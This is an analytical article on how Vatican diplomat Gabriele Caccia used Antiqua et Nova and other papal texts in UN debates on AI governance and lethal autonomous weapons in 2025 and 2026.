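# Archbishop Gabriele Caccia on AI at the United Nations after Antiqua et Nova and under Pope Leo XIV

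## Who is Archbishop Caccia, and what is Antiqua et Nova?

Archbishop Gabriele Caccia is an Italian papal diplomat. From January 2020 to March 2026 he represented the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, at the United Nations in New York. During his last fourteen months there, the Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on artificial intelligence (AI) and human intelligence, and the cardinals elected Pope Leo XIV after Pope Francis died. Caccia spoke about AI at the UN during this period.

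Caccia's record on AI is a small set of short diplomatic texts. Readers can compare them with the Vatican documents they draw on to see which texts he quoted, what he asked governments to do, and whether his sources changed with the pope. His private views on AI mostly cannot be known because of the job he held.

### Caccia's career

Caccia, a native of Milan, entered the Vatican's diplomatic service in 1991, according to the Holy See Mission's *Pope Francis Appoints Archbishop Gabriele Caccia Permanent Observer Of The Holy See* (2019). After two years in Tanzania, he spent sixteen years in Rome at the Secretariat of State, the department that runs the pope's diplomacy. Benedict XVI made him apostolic nuncio (a papal ambassador) in Lebanon in 2009, and Francis sent him to the Philippines in 2017. In November 2019 Francis named him Permanent Observer, the head of the Holy See's mission to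 the UN in New York, and he took up the post two months later.

Leo XIV appointed Caccia nuncio to the United States on 7 March 2026 (Holy See Press Office, *Resignations and Appointments*, 2026). He was still speaking at the UN on 25 March, when he read a statement on the victims of slavery. On 25 July 2026, the Holy See Press Office announced his successor at the UN, Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis, a Lebanese canon lawyer and former nuncio to the United Arab Emirates and Yemen. Other diplomats probably delivered most of the mission's statements in the intervening four months.

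### What the Holy See may do at the United Nations

The Holy See is a legal person in international law, separate from Vatican City, the small territory it governs. It has held observer status at the UN since 6 April 1964. The General Assembly set out its rights in a resolution of July 2004, reprinted in the Holy See Mission's *The Status of the Holy See at the United Nations*. Its envoy may speak in the general debate and on any agenda item in the plenary, after the last member state on the speakers' list. He may also reply to other speakers and circulate papers as official documents of the Assembly. He may not vote or put forward candidates.

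The Holy See may co-sponsor only draft resolutions that refer to the Holy See itself. The United Nations (2004) explained in a note by the Secretary-General that the Holy See may never be the sole sponsor. Caccia therefore could not submit a General Assembly resolution on AI or vote for one, but he could argue for one, and his staff could work on the wording with other delegations.

At conferences open to "all States", however, the Holy See has the same rights as a member state, including the vote. The UN uses that phrase to cover members of the UN and of its specialised agencies, and the Holy See belongs to at least one such agency. If governments ever negotiated an AI treaty at such a conference, the Holy See could vote on the text.

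Caccia has presented the Holy See's lack of a vote in the Assembly as an advantage. In Our Sunday Visitor's *Trust is needed for lasting peace, says Holy See diplomat at U.N*, he explained that observer status keeps the Holy See from entering the political arena directly and leaves it free to recall major principles. This partly explains why readers should expect his statements to focus more on principles than on drafting details.

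### How to read a statement by a papal envoy

Under the Church's *Code of Canon Law*, "Holy See" means the pope together with the Secretariat of State and the other offices of his administration, and observers at international meetings represent that whole body. According to the canon lawyer Roman Melnyk's *Pontifical Legation to the United Nations* (2009), the envoy sends UN documents to Rome, and the Secretary of State replies with instructions on what positions to take and what responses to propose.

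Melnyk wrote under a Vatican constitution that Francis replaced in 2022, but Caccia gave much the same account a little later. In *A Light to the World*, a 2024 interview in Columbia, the magazine of the Catholic fraternal order the Knights of Columbus, he said that the mission was in "constant consultations" with the Secretariat of State. He described part of his job as "translating messages from the Holy Father into the agenda of the U.N." The mission then had two other diplomats, a priest, four young lay negotiators, a network of outside experts and 24 interns.

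When Caccia read out a statement on AI, readers can safely infer that the Holy See held that position on that day. They can't tell from the text alone whether he, a colleague in New York or an official in Rome chose the quotations in it. He may well have believed every word, but his reading it is weak evidence of his private opinion, because he would have had to read the agreed position anyway.

Texts in his own voice are somewhat better evidence. The Holy See Mission (2026) printed both personal and official texts in its March newsletter. In a personal message on his new post, Caccia wrote of joy, trepidation and his own limitations. In the official statements, on subjects from women's access to justice to racism, he spoke for the Holy See and several times quoted Pope Leo. In the *Columbia* interview, which falls somewhere between the two, Caccia raised AI without being asked about it.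 He pointed to a "Rome Declaration" (apparently the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 statement of principles from the Pontifical Academy for Life) and to Francis's message for the 2024 World Day of Peace. AI was therefore one of his themes before *Antiqua et Nova* appeared, and he already approached it through papal texts.

### The authorship and authority of the note

The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith issued *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) jointly with the Dicastery for Culture and Education. Both are departments of the Vatican's central administration. The title page names both, though writers often credit the doctrinal office alone. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández and Monsignor Armando Matteo signed for the doctrinal office, and Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça and Bishop Paul Tighe signed for culture and education. Francis approved the text on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication.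 The signatories dated it 28 January, the feast of Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian on whose account of the intellect they rely. The Holy See Press Office published the text in its bulletin, *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), the same day.

A note of this kind ranks below an encyclical, a teaching letter that the pope issues in his own name, but above a discussion paper. Under the Vatican's *Donum Veritatis* (1990), an instruction on the work of theologians, texts that the doctrinal office issues with the pope's express approval share in his "ordinary magisterium", his regular teaching authority short of infallible definitions. Parts of a text can still differ in weight. Theologians are to consider the type of document, how insistently the Church repeats a teaching and how it words it, and the instruction notes that some interventions mix firm principles with "contingent and conjectural elements".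 *Antiqua et Nova* has both, since its teaching on human dignity is old and often repeated, while its descriptions of what AI systems can do reflect the technology of early 2025.

The document's purpose was also unusual. The doctrinal office often writes notes to correct errors, but this one was not written for that purpose, according to the commentary *AI and the Vatican*. In an essay also titled *Antiqua et nova*, Alexander Filipović, a social ethicist at the University of Vienna, describes the note as a summary of what the pope and various Vatican authorities had already said about AI.

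Caccia's sources can be hard to trace because much of Antiqua et Nova consists of quotations from Francis. The phrase "wisdom of heart", which recurs from the note's introduction to its closing pages, comes from a message that Francis published in January 2024. A diplomat who used it in 2025 might have taken it from the note or directly from the pope. Without an explicit reference in the speech or its footnotes, the shared phrase shows only that the speech and the note draw on common ideas.

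### What the two dicasteries argue

*Antiqua et Nova* has 117 paragraphs. News coverage focused on its call for ethical oversight and regulation, but as the American Catholic magazine Commonweal pointed out, much of the text is a reflection on what a human being is. The practical guidance depends on that reflection.

The two dicasteries think the first mistake is to use the word "intelligence" for both humans and machines as if it had one meaning. In AI research, they write, the word is functional, and a system counts as intelligent if it produces appropriate responses, regardless of how it produces them. Their example is the test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which a machine passes if a person cannot distinguish its behaviour from a human being's. They describe human intelligence, by contrast, as a faculty of the whole person.

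*Antiqua et Nova* then describes human intelligence. It takes from Aquinas the distinction between *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth, and *ratio*, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgment. Both belong to a creature whose soul and body form a single nature. People therefore learn through their senses, their emotions and the events of their lives, such as an illness or a reconciliation. Intelligence is also relational, because people learn with and through others. Finally, it is open to truth, because people look well beyond what is useful or measurable to ask why things are as they are, and in the end ask about God.

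By this standard, AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think." In a footnote, the dicasteries accept the word "thinking" for machines only if it means calculation, and elsewhere they describe understanding meaning as distinctly human. They conclude that AI should be seen as a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it. Andrea Tornielli (2025) makes the same point more bluntly in *AI*, an article for the Vatican newspaper, where he calls AI a tool with a misleading name.

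The dicasteries insist on the distinction for a moral reason. They argue that if intelligence is reduced to performing tasks, people will come to value one another by performance too, and an unconscious patient or a frail old person will seem to be worth less. In their view, human dignity does not depend on any skill, and they apply this principle in later paragraphs to subjects including inequality, war and the "technocratic paradigm" (the outlook that treats every problem as solvable by technology alone).

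From the same premises, the dicasteries conclude that ultimate responsibility for a decision made with AI must rest with the human decision-makers. Only a person has a conscience and can accept the consequences of a choice, so only a person is a moral agent. Near the end of the document they quote the Russian philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine." They also say that someone must be accountable at every stage of the process, but admit that this is hard to arrange. The workings of deep neural networks are difficult to follow, so it can be hard to tell who is at fault when something goes wrong, and human control may shrink as systems learn more independently. The dicasteries spread responsibility widely, from developers to the users who delegate a task, and they want regulation that keeps every legal entity accountable for its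 use of AI.

### Turing's objection

Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which the dicasteries cite for his test, contains a serious objection to this account of intelligence. Turing considered the view that a machine cannot think unless it has feelings and is aware of what it does. He answered that nobody has direct access to another mind. People credit each other with thought on the evidence of speech and behaviour, and anyone who rejects the same evidence from a machine must explain why they accept it from a person. He also considered the view that thinking belongs to the immortal soul, and replied that this seemed to limit God's power to give a soul to something else. Applied to *Antiqua et Nova*, the objection would be that although human beings become intelligent through bodies, relationships and a search for truth, it does not follow that nothing could become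 intelligent in another way.

The best reply draws on the fact, which the dicasteries mention in passing, that AI systems learn from vast records of human experience. When a neighbour describes grief, the simplest explanation is that he has grieved, since he has a body and a history much like the listener's. When a program trained on millions of such descriptions produces another, its training is enough to explain it. Even if the words are identical, they are weaker evidence of a mind when they come from the program. The dicasteries do not put it in quite this way, but the argument fits their complaint that the Turing test ignores how a machine arrives at its responses.

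This reply weakens the evidence but does not prove that there is no thought behind the words. The dicasteries claim more than this supports when they write in a footnote that even a future artificial general intelligence, a system able to perform any task within the scope of human intelligence, would "still remain functional", however intelligent it appeared. No performance by a machine could count against that claim, which seems to rest on a doctrine of the soul that many governments at the UN do not share. The conclusion about responsibility is stronger, because a government can hold companies, officials and armies answerable for what their AI systems do without deciding whether the systems think.

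### The change of pope

Francis died on 21 April 2025, less than three months after the note appeared. On 8 May the cardinals elected the American Robert Prevost, who took the name Leo XIV. Under Vatican law a papal envoy's office does not normally lapse when a pope dies, so Caccia remained in his post during the vacancy.

The date of a statement is therefore only a rough guide to which pope's views it reflects. In the weeks after Leo's election, Caccia might still have been working from instructions written under Francis. *Antiqua et Nova* also kept its standing after Francis, who had approved it, died. Leo did not publish his own encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, until 2026, and for most of Caccia's remaining time at the UN the note was the fullest Vatican document on the subject that he could quote.

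## How did Caccia use Antiqua et Nova in the UN debates on AI and development?

On 6 and 7 May 2025, the two days before the cardinals elected Leo XIV, Caccia spoke about AI at two UN meetings on development. At both, he asked for international rules for AI based on shared ethical principles. He cited *Antiqua et Nova* three times on 7 May. He did not name it on 6 May, although several of his phrases that day resemble its wording. He did not quote a pope by name on either day.

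### The three citations of 7 May

At the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation for sustainable development, Caccia (2025) said that AI could be an extraordinary tool and give many more people access to knowledge. He also warned that exclusive reliance on it, without checks and balances, could harm social relations and worsen inequality. He supported both warnings with *Antiqua et Nova*.

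On social relations, Caccia quoted the definition of the technocratic paradigm in paragraph 54, where Antiqua et Nova adds that people often set aside human dignity and fraternity for the sake of efficiency under this paradigm. He quoted accurately but left out the opening, where the document credits the term to Francis and warns that people might use AI to promote this outlook. He also left out the end of the paragraph, which calls for a "more human" kind of progress.

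Caccia then drew a conclusion that is not in paragraph 54. He said that systematically using AI as the standard way of solving problems may discourage solidarity, mutual help and debate, "thus isolating people and weakening the social fabric." He did not explain how, but his reasoning is probably that people with a problem usually have to ask someone for help, and that asking creates ties they would not form by taking every problem to a machine. The harm would therefore arise even if the machine's answers were always right, so this worry differs from the more common ones about error and bias.

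Antiqua et Nova contains parts of this idea. It warns that AI could lead people to "a harmful sense of isolation" (paragraph 58) and that a fully digital economy would lose solutions that people now reach by talking to each other (paragraph 65). Caccia, or whoever drafted for him, combined such concerns into a single claim about AI as the default. He offered no evidence for it, and the note acknowledges that AI can help people form genuine connections (paragraph 63). The claim also doesn't hold for people who had nobody to ask, since they lose no relationship by asking a machine. It is most plausible where an institution replaces its staff with AI and leaves people no alternative, and Caccia's words "systematically" and "exclusive" suggest that he had such cases in mind.

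Caccia drew his warning about inequality from paragraph 76, which is about health care. Antiqua et Nova argues there that as medicine turns towards prevention and lifestyle, AI may favour people who already have better care and food. The result would be a "medicine for the rich", while others struggle to get even basic services. Caccia put only "medicine for the rich" in quotation marks, but he reused much of the wording around it, including "may inadvertently favor" and "those with financial means".

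He also widened the argument to any society in which basic services are "necessarily or even exclusively AI-driven", giving health as one example. He described the poor as lacking access to the technology, whereas in paragraph 76 they lack the basic services themselves. The change suits a forum on development, because a government that ran its clinics and benefits offices through AI alone would shut out anyone without a phone or a connection, even if the services were free.

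Caccia's last citation, from paragraph 5, is of the belief that technological advances should serve "the human person and the common good." In their introduction, the dicasteries explain that they wrote mainly for parents, teachers, pastors and bishops who pass on the faith, but also hoped to reach others who share this belief. Caccia instead presented it as a standard for governments to keep in mind when they set up international bodies for AI. This is fair, since the belief runs through the whole note, and the dicasteries trace it in a footnote to the Catechism and to *Gaudium et Spes*, a 1965 document of the Second Vatican Council. It was also tactful at the UN, because a government can accept the belief without accepting any Catholic doctrine. Caccia used nothing from the note's account of the soul and the intellect, and did not mention God.

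### Echoes in the speech of 6 May

The day before, Caccia had spoken at a special meeting on AI held by the Economic and Social Council, the UN's main body for economic and social policy. The organisers had asked how to balance regulation and innovation while keeping ethics central. In the text published by the Holy See (2025), Caccia replied that the international community has an important responsibility to regulate AI "in its many forms". The text has no footnotes, and its only quotation comes from the Pact for the Future, which governments adopted at the UN in September 2024.

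Some of the phrases Caccia did not mark as quotations can still be traced to sources. He called AI "an extraordinary technological achievement", and Antiqua et Nova uses the same words in paragraph 30. He cited the document a day later, so the drafter probably had it at hand. But the phrase is ordinary enough for two writers to reach it separately. Caccia also used it differently, going on to mention AI's risks, whereas Antiqua et Nova concedes AI's achievements before explaining what it cannot do.

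Another of Caccia's sentences sounds just as much like *Antiqua et Nova* but almost certainly has a different source. He said that a healthy policy on AI must place technological innovations "within the larger project of seeking the common good." The closest match is the Vatican's *Message of the Holy Father to the President of Republic of France* (2025), which Francis sent to the AI summit in Paris that February. It praised the summit as an example of "a healthy politics that situates technological innovations within a greater project" seeking the common good. Both sentences present the same ideas in the same order, and their small differences look like differences in translation. The French word *politique*, for example, can mean either "politics" or "policy".

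Caccia also wanted AI to promote fraternity and to preserve "critical thinking and the capacity for discernment." Fraternity appears in paragraphs 48 and 50 of the note, both times in a quotation from Francis. The best match for the other two ideas is paragraph 82, on education, which says schools should promote critical thinking and teach "a discerning approach" to online and AI-generated content. That passage is also quoted from an earlier text, and it is about teaching people to use AI, whereas Caccia spoke about how AI should be developed and used in general. The similarity is not enough to identify his source.

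### His other statements on development

Apart from remarks on weapons, the mission's newsletters for May, July and October 2025 contain no other AI passage by Caccia. The Holy See Mission (2025) summarised his speech of 13 May on child labour, in which he called for education, health care and protection for children. In July he spoke on development finance, health, women and girls, and the debts of poor countries and small island states, according to the Holy See Mission's *Holy See's Delegation at the 4th International Conference on Financing for Development* (2025). None of these summaries mentions AI, and neither do the titles of his October speeches on sustainable development, poverty and social questions, which the Holy See Mission (2025) lists by title only.

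The mission's summary of the 7 May speech did not mention *Antiqua et Nova*, although Caccia had cited it three times. The full text of another speech may therefore contain a sentence or two on AI that its summary omits, but AI is unlikely to have been a main theme of any of these speeches.

Archbishop Paul Gallagher, not Caccia, gave the Holy See's statements on women, youth, mental health and AI at the high-level meetings of September 2025 (Holy See Mission, 2025). Gallagher is in effect the pope's foreign minister.

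### Can the Rome Call support binding rules?

On both days in May Caccia held up the Rome Call for AI Ethics as a source of principles. The Pontifical Academy for Life signed it on 28 February 2020 together with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and Italy's innovation ministry, according to the Rome Call's *The call*. The signatories committed themselves to six principles:

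- **Transparency:** everyone must be able to understand AI systems.
- **Inclusion:** the systems must not discriminate against anyone.
- **Accountability:** someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does.
- **Impartiality:** the systems must not follow or create biases.
- **Reliability:** the systems must work dependably.
- **Security and privacy:** the systems must be secure and respect their users' privacy.

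In the original wording, quoted in the Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome*, the third principle was "responsibility", and it asked designers and deployers only to proceed responsibly and transparently. The newer wording is stricter and closer to *Antiqua et Nova*, because it requires a person to answer for each system. Caccia said "responsibility" on 6 May and "accountability" on 7 May, so his drafters may have worked from both versions.

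The Call is voluntary. When it appeared, Fortune (2020) suggested that it might be criticised, as AI charters usually are, as vague, impractical and lacking means of enforcement. It also noted that Google, Facebook and Amazon had not signed. Other institutions joined later. For instance, the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* announced a summit at which eight universities would sign. Caccia told the Economic and Social Council that the signatories included governments and international organisations as well as companies.

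He claimed that the Call offers an ethical basis that future regulation will need and that can help lawmakers, but not that it binds anyone. In its section on rights, the Call also asks for regulations that protect people, especially the weak.

A legislature would still have to work out most of the details. The 2020 text calls for AI systems to be explainable "in principle", and the current one calls for everyone to be able to understand them. Because deep neural networks are opaque, a law that copied the current wording might forbid most modern AI. Lawmakers would have to decide which systems a company must explain, to whom and in how much detail, and signatories who agree on the principle could disagree about all of this. Only governments can turn the commitment to accountability into a legal duty, so the Call is most useful as a starting point, since a company that has signed it cannot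 easily argue that accountability is not its responsibility.

### Guardrails for the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel

On 7 May 2025 Caccia asked the international community to establish "common ethical guardrails" as it developed bodies such as the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel. Governments had promised both bodies in the 2024 Global Digital Compact but were still negotiating the details. Spain and Costa Rica led the talks, and the General Assembly approved the two bodies by consensus that August, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss safety, gaps in capacity between countries and how well national rules fit together, but not military AI. The Panel assesses the scientific evidence.

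Neither body can impose guardrails on anyone. Caccia seems to have meant common principles, which he said in his speech of 6 May would "guide" the two bodies. Such principles could affect even a scientific panel's work, because the panel has to decide which harms to study. If its members do not count isolation or the loss of mutual help as harms, they will collect no evidence on the worry Caccia raised.

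### The American objection

The strongest opposition to this programme came from the United States. On 24 September 2025, the day before the UN launched the Global Dialogue, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told a Security Council debate on AI that the United States "totally" rejected any attempt to put AI under central international control or global rules, as Axios (2025) reported.

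Kratsios argued that broad overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. He also dismissed "ideological fixations" on social equity, climate catastrophe and existential risk. CSIS says the administration saw international AI rules as burdensome and open to Chinese influence, and preferred to spread American technology and standards. The United States stayed away from the launch. Kratsios again rejected global AI governance at a summit in New Delhi, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

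Kratsios was not answering Caccia, but they disagree about more than procedure. Caccia's argument from paragraph 76 is about social equity, which Kratsios treats as a distraction. They also differ on the purpose of voluntary principles. An American official could concede that the Global Dialogue has no power to control anything today, but point out that Caccia himself presented a voluntary charter as the basis for future regulation. A government that opposes binding rules has a reason to avoid talks meant to produce them. But a treaty would bind only the states that accepted it, and a government that stays away loses its chance to shape the text.

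Other diplomats gave the Holy See's answer. In the same Security Council debate, Gallagher called for a "human-centered approach" and cited *Antiqua et Nova*, but in the text published by the Holy See (2025) he does not reply directly to Washington. Four days after the launch, in the Holy See's *Better Together* (2025), he told the General Assembly that isolationism leads to instability and that no country can deal with technological disruption alone, again without naming the United States.

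The Holy See addressed the argument about innovation more directly in 2026, after Caccia had left New York. In June, its mission told the co-chairs of the Scientific Panel that rigorous assessment of AI was "an act of responsibility" and not an obstacle to progress (Holy See, 2026). At the Global Dialogue's first meeting, in Geneva in July, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, its envoy there, said the Holy See was not asking for "obstacles for their own sake" (de Carvalho, 2026, *Holy See*). He described robust governance as a condition for progress that serves everyone.

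This does not fully answer Kratsios's fear of centralised power. Balestrero's best reply was that power over AI is already concentrating in a few corporations, and that international cooperation should respect the different levels of the global community. *Antiqua et Nova* makes a similar point in paragraph 110, applying the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, which holds that families, companies, governments and international organisations should each act at their proper level. A government that accepted this principle could support some global rules and still oppose a powerful central regulator. The Holy See has not specified which decisions about AI belong at the UN.

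## What did Caccia ask states to do about AI in weapons?

Three times in 2025, Caccia urged states to agree by 2026 on a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack human targets without a person deciding on each attack. The third time, he also told every state not to develop or use such weapons in the meantime. He did not cite *Antiqua et Nova* on any of these occasions, and the Holy See had made both demands before the note appeared.

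### The Disarmament Commission and the Security Council

At the UN Disarmament Commission, governments discuss principles for disarmament and recommend them to the General Assembly. Caccia (2025) told the commission that the growing weaponisation of AI and other new technologies "could pose further existential risks." He had just discussed nuclear war, so by "further" he probably meant risks in addition to that one. He did not explain how AI might endanger humanity's existence. His statement is dated 7 April, but *Holy See warns global nuclear disarmament, AI regulation 'imperative' at UN* (Christian, 2025) gives the delivery date as 8 April.

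He encouraged nations to work together on a legal framework for these technologies. He conceded that writing one might be beyond the Commission's scope, but hoped that its principles would contribute to binding agreements elsewhere. In a footnote, he cites section 8 of Francis's message for the 2024 World Day of Peace, where Francis urged nations to work together on a binding treaty on AI. Caccia's wording is similar, but he replaces the treaty with a looser "legal framework".

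He did not mention autonomous weapons or a deadline, although the Holy See had endorsed the 2026 date six months earlier. The Commission's limited role is a better explanation for this than a change of policy, because he asked for the treaty six weeks later.

On 22 May 2025, two weeks after Leo's election, Caccia strongly supported a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons by 2026 in a Security Council debate on protecting civilians (Holy See, 2025). He said that keeping decisions over life and death under "meaningful human control" was a moral responsibility as well as a matter of legal accountability. The phrase means that a person, not a machine, makes the real decision to use lethal force, but governments disagree about what this requires. For example, a soldier with ten seconds to approve a computer's choice of target is formally in control but has little chance to notice a mistake.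 Caccia did not say how much control he would consider enough, and the published text has no footnotes.

He may also have spoken about these weapons ten days earlier. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament meetings, lists two Holy See speeches at UN talks on 12 and 13 May in its *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). They were given in the sessions on humanitarian and ethical questions. But the organisation recorded the speaker only as "Mr.", so neither speech can safely be attributed to Caccia.

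### Four statements to the First Committee

Caccia spoke on 17 October in the general debate of the First Committee, the General Assembly committee on disarmament and international security. He warned of a new arms race in which states build AI into military systems "with enormous destructive potential" and extend their competition to outer space and missile defence (Holy See, 2025). The warning comes in a passage on nuclear weapons, so he probably meant mainly those weapons. He made no separate demand about the AI in them, and went on to the Holy See's usual requests for nuclear disarmament.

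Later in the same speech he said that lethal autonomous weapons cross every legal, security, humanitarian and ethical boundary. He urged all member states to support the Secretary-General's call for a treaty banning them by 2026. His claim that the weapons cross every legal boundary goes too far. If they already broke every law, states would hardly need a new treaty to prohibit them, and the treaty's opponents argue that existing law is enough.

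Four days later, in the debate on nuclear weapons, Caccia (2025) warned that AI in nuclear command and control shortens the time for decisions, reduces human oversight and makes miscalculation more likely. If a system falsely reports an incoming attack and recommends a response within minutes, for example, officials have less time to discover the error, and they may hesitate to overrule a system that is usually right.

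Yet he asked only for "sustained attention" to the problem. He could have asked nuclear-armed states to promise that a person would always decide whether to launch. He may have held back because the Holy See wants to abolish nuclear weapons and does not want to endorse a safer way of keeping them. But such a promise would not prevent disarmament, and it might avert a catastrophe while the weapons still exist.

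On 24 October, in the debate on conventional weapons, Caccia compared autonomous weapons with landmines (Holy See, 2025). He said that anyone, including a civilian, can set off a mine by accident, and that this makes mines incompatible with humanity and international law. He extended "the same concern" to all weapons that operate without meaningful human control. The comparison fits because in both cases the person who deploys the weapon does not choose the particular victim, but it is imperfect because an autonomous weapon, unlike a mine, might be able to tell a soldier from a child.

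He again called for the treaty, now due "by next year", and added that all states "must refrain from developing or employing" the weapons in the meantime. This was his strongest demand of the year because it would have required governments to stop their programmes at once, without waiting for their rivals to sign the treaty.

In his 27 October statement on outer space, Caccia (2025) asked states to keep space exclusively for peaceful purposes. He did not mention AI, although he had linked the two subjects ten days earlier.

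On both 17 and 24 October, Caccia quoted Pope Leo to criticise world military spending, which Caccia put at 2.7 trillion dollars for 2024. The quotation came from a June 2025 address to Catholic aid agencies, in which Leo asked how leaders could betray people's desire for peace with "propaganda about weapons buildup". Caccia gave no papal or Vatican source for what he said about AI in any of the October statements.

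### Antiqua et Nova on war

Caccia could have drawn on paragraphs 98 to 103 of *Antiqua et Nova*, in which the two dicasteries discuss war. They first quote Francis's argument that people who fight by remote control see less of the devastation they cause and feel less responsible for it. They then argue that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, which weakens the principle that war must be a last resort in self-defence.

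The second argument is that a leader who risks none of his own soldiers has less reason to keep negotiating. Caccia did not use it in any of these statements, though it would have suited the First Committee. A government can accept it without sharing any Catholic belief, and it applies even to a machine that never hits the wrong person.

*Antiqua et Nova* objects in paragraph 100 that lethal autonomous weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgment, and it recalls that Francis wanted states to reconsider developing them and to prohibit their use. Caccia went a little further on 24 October, when he told states to stop developing them as well.

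The note and Caccia's April statement both refer to existential risk. In paragraph 101 the dicasteries attribute the worry to "some AI researchers" and explain that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely to machines capable of large-scale destruction. They think the danger deserves serious attention, but in the next paragraph they call misuse by people with malicious intentions the "more immediate and pressing concern". Caccia raised the possibility on behalf of the Holy See, gave no reason and did not rank it against other dangers. His use of the term is poor evidence that he was working from the note, since the term is common in debates about AI and his footnote in that passage refers to Francis.

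In a footnote to paragraph 100, *Antiqua et Nova* itself quotes a statement on autonomous weapons that the Holy See's mission in New York made to the Disarmament Commission in April 2024, when Caccia headed the mission. The mission had argued that such weapons "can never be morally responsible subjects" capable of complying with the laws of war. So when one of Caccia's statements resembles this part of the note, the idea may have come from his own office or from Francis's speeches rather than the note.

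### Archbishop Gallagher's speech

Archbishop Paul Gallagher, not Caccia, gave the only Holy See speech on weapons from these months that cites *Antiqua et Nova*. He gave it in the Security Council's debate on AI, which opened on 24 September 2025, and the text published by the Holy See (2025) is dated the 25th. The mission put the speech on the same website as Caccia's statements, so a reader could easily credit it to Caccia.

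Gallagher asked for an immediate moratorium on developing or using lethal autonomous weapons and a binding agreement to keep decisions over life and death under meaningful human control. He mentioned no deadline. His reason was that the weapons lack "the unique human capacity for moral judgment and ethical decision-making," and he cited paragraph 100 in a footnote.

The argument is that killing a person can be justified only if someone weighs the reasons for and against it and answers for the result. A machine can calculate whether an object matches the description of a target, but it cannot weigh those reasons or bear guilt. A better algorithm would not change that, so Gallagher could speak of "inviolable boundaries" rather than limits that depend on error rates.

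The usual objection is that a commander uses moral judgment when deciding to launch the weapon, just as he does when firing a missile. This is persuasive if the weapon searches a small area at sea for warships, because the commander knows roughly what it will attack. It is much less persuasive if the weapon spends hours searching a city for people who look like fighters, because the commander has approved only a description and nobody has judged whether the particular person attacked may be killed. The argument therefore supports requiring human judgment close to the attack better than it supports banning every weapon with some autonomy.

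The Holy See had made this argument before *Antiqua et Nova*. In 2024, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero told experts in Geneva that no set of algorithms could replicate the human capacity for moral judgment, Fox News reported. The Holy See had called for a moratorium by September 2023, when Gallagher asked world leaders to pause these weapons until they could negotiate an agreement, according to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023).

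In his October statements, Caccia, like Gallagher in his speech, described "a new arms race marked by the integration of" AI into military systems and named space and missile defence. Both men also used the phrase "unprecedented level of uncertainty", Gallagher about this arms race and Caccia about AI in nuclear weapons. This much shared wording within a month suggests that the same people drafted both texts or that Caccia's staff reused Gallagher's. But Caccia did not repeat the sentence about moral judgment that Gallagher had drawn from *Antiqua et Nova*.

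### October 2024 and October 2025 compared

The fairest test of what changed is to compare two of Caccia's opening statements to the First Committee. He gave the first under Francis in October 2024, three months before *Antiqua et Nova*, and the second under Leo on 17 October 2025.

| Subject | October 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty by 2026 | Welcomes the Secretary-General's recommendation | Urges all member states to support it |
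| Weapons to ban | Those that operate "without human control or supervision" | Those that operate "without meaningful human control" |
| Main reason | Only human beings, guided by conscience, can ensure lawful use | The weapons cross legal, security, humanitarian and ethical boundaries |
| AI in other weapons | AI is becoming central to how wars are fought | AI is part of a new arms race in highly destructive systems |
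| Pope quoted | Francis, on peace and on the ethics of the arms sector | Leo, on arms spending |

Caccia was therefore repeating an older demand for a treaty by 2026, and he put it more urgently as the date approached. The Holy See had also called in 2024 for norms to keep lethal autonomous weapons under human control. The change from "human control or supervision" to "meaningful human control" could matter in a negotiation. A government might escape the ban under the earlier wording by appointing a supervisor who watches a screen and never intervenes, while the later wording would require it to show that the supervisor could really decide.

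Caccia's general statement of 2025 added a warning about an AI arms race but attached no new demand to it. His call on 24 October for all states to refrain from developing the weapons was not new either, since it amounts to the moratorium that Gallagher had wanted since 2023. In 2024 Caccia had briefly explained why a person must decide, and had supported the AI passage with a quotation from Francis's 2024 peace message. In 2025 he asserted that the weapons cross ethical boundaries but did not explain how.

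### The Secretary-General's deadline

The 2026 date came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who proposed it in his 2023 policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace*. He wanted states to conclude a treaty by then. It would ban autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war, and regulate all other autonomous weapons.

Caccia supported the ban and the date but did not mention the second half of the proposal, regulation, which would probably cover far more weapons in practice than the ban. Many defensive systems already fire at incoming missiles automatically because people are too slow. Few governments would agree to scrap these systems, but they might agree to limits on where the systems operate and what they attack.

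Caccia consistently presented 2026 as the deadline for a finished treaty, which agrees with the 2023 brief. An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), instead describes 2026 as Guterres's deadline for launching negotiations.

### The case against a new treaty

The United States and Russia have been the most prominent opponents of new binding rules. Their main legal argument is that the laws of war already apply to every weapon. An army must distinguish fighters from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm whether it uses a rifle or an autonomous drone, so the two countries argue that governments should clarify and apply the existing rules.

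In a 2018 working paper for the Geneva talks, the United States also suggested that autonomy could help forces identify targets more accurately and reduce harm to civilians. If so, a broad ban would make war worse for the civilians it was meant to protect. Military competition gives governments another reason to pursue autonomy. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the armed forces to incorporate AI and autonomy more fully, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026). A month later Monsignor Daniel Pacho, a Vatican diplomat, repeated the call for a moratorium in Geneva.

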